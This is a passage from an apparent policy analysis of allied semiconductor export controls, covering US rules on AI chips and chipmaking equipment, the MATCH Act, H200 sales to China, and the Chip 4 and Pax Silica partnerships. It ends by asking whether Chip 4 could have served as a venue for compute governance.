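It is unclear who arranged the 2022 authorization. The four governments had held their first Chip 4 meeting about two weeks earlier, but no account of that meeting mentions the Korean companies' fabs in China. The United States and South Korea announced a bilateral working group on export controls in November 2022, after BIS had granted the authorization.

The origin of the 2023 permissions is better documented. BIS credited "close consultations" between the United States and South Korea, through channels that included the Korea-U.S. Supply Chain and Commercial Dialogue and its working group on export controls. BIS did not mention Chip 4, but there may have been other channels, and it might have preferred not to credit a group that made Seoul uncomfortable because Taiwan was a member. However, Chip 4's only documented meeting in 2023 did not deal with export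 controls, according to a Taiwanese official, and a bilateral channel was a natural place to discuss permissions for two Korean companies.

The US committee that runs the VEU programme agreed to remove the three fabs from the list. BIS did not mention any consultation with Seoul in either the legal text or the announcement.

According to accounts of the Dalian talks, the company negotiated directly with the Commerce Department, and the Treasury and the White House were also involved. The accounts do not mention Chip 4 or any role for the South Korean government, although Seoul may have raised the matter privately. South Korean authorities did intervene over a related plan to list Solidigm on a US stock exchange, which they feared could harm SK hynix's shareholders. SK hynix suspended that plan in October 2026, citing market conditions.

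## Where allies coordinated on AI chips, and whether Chip 4 governed compute

In late January 2023, about three weeks before Chip 4's second meeting, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made the main agreement among allies to limit China's access to chipmaking equipment. South Korea and Taiwan took no part.

### The agreement with Japan and the Netherlands

The United States wanted Japan and the Netherlands to use their own laws to restrict the chipmaking machines that its October 2022 controls did not reach. At talks in Washington, both governments agreed. The three governments never published a text of the agreement, so outsiders have to infer its terms from the national rules that followed.

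Japan's trade ministry added 23 types of equipment to its control list from 23 July 2023, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The rule does not name China. It offers a simpler procedure for exports to 42 countries and territories, including South Korea and Taiwan but not China.

The Dutch government had kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019 by withholding a licence. From 1 September 2023, it also required licences for the company's more advanced immersion machines, the next best kind of lithography tool. BIS went further in October 2023 and claimed authority over two older immersion models if they were going to advanced Chinese fabs. A year later, the Dutch government took over licensing for those two models, so the restriction the US wanted remained in place under Dutch control.

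The Japanese and Dutch rules are narrower than the American ones because they cover only listed machines, not everything an advanced Chinese fab buys. The allies had still not closed the gap by July 2026, when Chen and Tozzi (2026) argued in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that Washington must rally its partners to keep such machines from China.

### US rules that reached companies in allied countries

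On 2 December 2024, BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Exporters needed a licence to send China any HBM with a bandwidth above two gigabytes per second per square millimetre, a limit low enough to cover every type then in production. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron made almost all the world's supply. Because Korean fabs use American machines, the foreign direct product rule also applied to their HBM, without Seoul having to pass any law.

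BIS also applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, which it had left out in 2022. A machine built abroad could now need a US licence for export to China if it contained even one chip made with American technology. BIS exempted about thirty countries that it expected to run comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan.

If Chip 4 membership had earned a government Washington's trust on export controls, BIS would presumably have exempted all three partners. Instead, it left out South Korea and Taiwan. This had little effect on them, since neither has a toolmaker comparable to ASML or Tokyo Electron, but it shows that BIS based the exemptions on national export rules, not Chip 4 membership.

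In January 2025, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which grouped countries by their access to AI chips. The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, would have had almost unrestricted access. Most other countries would have faced limits on the total computing power they could import, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, would have remained largely shut out. The rule also covered the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, reports that BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and US partners. BIS rescinded it in November 2026.

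The rule that rescinded it, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with a different way around the controls. A Chinese company that cannot import restricted chips can rent them in a data centre elsewhere, for example in Malaysia. Since 19 November, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

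"Significant" means a total processing score above 12 million, using the measure from the 2022 controls, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 reach the limit. Data centres that already supply that much to such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts, because it sees less danger in them.

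The rule also requires licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. American-owned companies in these countries are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. BIS threatened import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls for countries that tolerate evasion.

The rule's chip packaging provisions matter most for Taiwan. In 2024, researchers found silicon made by TSMC inside an AI processor from Huawei, a blacklisted Chinese company, which suggested that a front company had placed the order. BIS has since presumed that advanced logic chips from a foreign foundry or packaging company are restricted AI chips unless good evidence shows otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption if the chip's designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is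 in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. Taiwanese companies therefore have to vet their customers for an American agency.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill in the US Congress, would press allies to align their equipment controls with American ones. The Dutch government has lobbied against it since June 2026, arguing that a sovereign country sets its own export controls.

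At a meeting on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position. EU trade chief Maroš Šefčovič said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in such disagreements, but it was relaying a Politico report and quoted ministers by name. Germany has a commercial stake too, because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with essential parts.

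Šefčovič also said that European controls work and that nothing leaks through them. This argument is weaker than the one about sovereignty, because the dispute is mostly about machines that European rules allow companies to sell and Washington wants restricted.

Congress may soon legislate on chip exports. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-level Nvidia chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act may be another. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that three China-focused measures were moving into the defence bill, and the MATCH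 Act is one of the article's tags.

### Selling H200s to China

While Congress considered stricter rules for allies, the Trump administration relaxed its restrictions on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell but far above the 2022 thresholds. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began to review license applications case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

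The US government takes a 25% share through a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia imports them into the United States, pays the tariff, and then ships them to China. The chips probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

This arrangement makes it harder for Washington to ask its partners for restraint. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should give up Chinese orders while the US Treasury earns money from Nvidia's sales to China. The closest thing to an official reply came in July 2026, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). But in the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation.

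Washington could better defend its policy by arguing that it is consistent to sell China chips while withholding lithography machines. A chip eventually wears out or becomes obsolete, so its buyer has to come back for more, while a lithography machine helps China make its own chips for many years. Beijing also seems to see a danger in this dependence, since it restricted H200 imports. About 600,000 of the chips were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November, nearly 800 times the number that would require a licence under the remote-access rule if a data centre abroad rented them to Chinese companies. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why.

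### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI and semiconductor supply chains that began in December 2025, is the closest thing to a successor to Chip 4. Its founding declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, goes further than anything Chip 4 published because it mentions coordinated enforcement to protect sensitive technologies.

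Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but has not signed Pax Silica. It was a "guest contributor" at the launch, alongside the EU, Canada and the OECD, according to Chen, Wu and Gorin in *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026*. Focus Taiwan reported that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state in charge of the initiative, said Washington did not want to duplicate its existing economic dialogue with Taipei. He also asked for room to let "sensitive conversations unfold on a bilateral basis", which suggests that Taiwan's diplomatic status was one obstacle, as it had been in Chip 4.

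On 27 January 2026, the two sides signed a separate statement in which Taiwan formally endorsed the declaration's principles, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* cites the State Department's published version. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) described Taiwan as a "non-signatory participant" in June. Taiwan is often called an "observer", which slightly understates its role given that endorsement.

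Other governments joined quickly. The Netherlands signed in June 2026 despite the quarrel over the MATCH Act (Martindale, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*, 2026), and the European Commission announced the EU's signature the same week (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the group now includes 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan.

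| | Chip 4 | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Members | United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | 24 countries and the EU |
| Taiwan | Full member | Takes part without signing |
| Netherlands | Outside | Signed in June 2026 |
| Subject | Chip supply, mainly shortages | AI, chips, minerals, energy and logistics |
| Known output | A proposal for an early-warning system | Joint declarations, a planned fund and a planned cargo-tracking project |
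| Binding export limits | None | None |

Washington also expects more loyalty from Pax Silica's members than it did from Chip 4's. According to *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026), a draft State Department letter to 35 partner countries warned that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese AI initiatives. South Korea had joined the Chip 4 talks while insisting it did not aim to exclude anyone.

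On 15 November 2026, ten of the members signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and infrastructure: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists the five working groups they proposed:

- innovation policy;
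- adoption of advanced AI;
- supply-chain cooperation;
- secure industrial hubs;
- technology security and resilience.

The last group is the natural place to discuss export controls. But according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration imposes no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, and any concrete measure depends on later decisions by the participants. The text does not name China, though Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) called the signing a message to Beijing four days before a US-China summit. Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML respectively, did not sign.

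Singapore's position shows that the declaration has little to do with the actual controls. On the day Singapore signed as a partner trusted to help protect AI technology, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule that places it among the five countries with an "unacceptable risk of diversion". Singapore now needs American licences to import most of that technology.

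Bean, who supports Pax Silica, notes that critics find it non-binding, unfocused and inconsistent in its membership, and that it has produced few tangible results. For one project, the State Department has offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Bean thinks the system's tracking data could help governments enforce export controls on AI chips. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received the money.

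### What compute governance requires

Compute governance means using control over computing hardware, or knowledge of it, to influence who can develop AI and under what conditions. The usual starting point is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues. They argue that hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms because officials can find, count and withhold it, and because few companies make it. A government can use hardware to govern AI in three ways.

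- **Visibility** means knowing who has large amounts of compute and what they use it for. Governments could keep a register of AI chips or require cloud companies to report very large training runs.
- **Allocation** means influencing who gets compute, through subsidies, shared facilities or export limits.
- **Enforcement** means making rules hold, for example by cutting off supplies to violators or building limits into the chips.

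Sastry and colleagues also warn that clumsy versions of these measures could invade privacy, harm the economy and concentrate power. A group can therefore do useful work without governing compute.

Chip 4 came closest to governing compute in the area of visibility. But even if Taiwan's early-warning system had gone ahead, it would have alerted governments to supply disruptions, such as a Japanese chemical plant stopping production, without showing them who owns large numbers of AI chips. The more direct efforts to track chips are American, such as the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exporters to verify where their AI chips are.

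Chip 4 took no documented action on allocation. The original plan included talks on subsidies, which can influence where companies build fabs, but the four governments announced no joint funding. BIS decided which Chinese companies could buy H200s and, in January 2025, proposed import limits for most of the world.

Chip 4 had no rules to enforce, no inspectors, no reporting duties and no penalty for a member that ignored the others. Taiwan restricted exports to Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in June 2025, but it did so under its own trade law.

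Chip 4 would need the help of the Netherlands, which is not a member, to stop China from making advanced AI chips, because only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. It could track or ration existing AI chips without Dutch help, because its members are home to the main designers and manufacturers.

### Whether Chip 4 could have become a venue for it

The best argument for Chip 4's potential is based on this concentration. A register of AI chips could have begun with production records from a handful of companies, each answering to one of the four governments. Larger groups find it harder to agree on a register. New institutions also often begin with vague talks, so two short video calls do not prove the idea was hopeless.

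Haydn Belfield, who co-wrote the 2024 framework, described a stronger institution in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025). Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises countries civilian nuclear technology if they forgo nuclear weapons. Unlike Chip 4, it would set a condition for access, have an agency check that countries met it, and penalize those that did not. Belfield presents it as building on the existing chip export controls, not on Chip 4.

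Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name and model from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with other countries and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting the first two commitments. Sharing benefits is the largest addition, because it gives countries without a chip industry a reason to accept the arrangement. The plan does not depend on Chip 4.

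Both plans would suit a group of key suppliers, but Chip 4 was a poor candidate. Japan and South Korea were uneasy about Taiwan's membership, so they would have found a binding agreement with inspections much harder to explain to Beijing than talks about shortages. Washington also had little reason to share decisions on AI chips when the foreign direct product rule already let it make them alone. An agreement among the four would have become more attractive if a supplier could escape that rule by replacing its American machines, but no advanced fab was close to doing so.

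Pax Silica has more members and money, but its policy on AI regulation fits poorly with Belfield's and O'Keefe's plans, which would both require participating countries to regulate their most capable AI systems. The declaration that nearly three dozen countries signed at Pax Silica's June summit favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).
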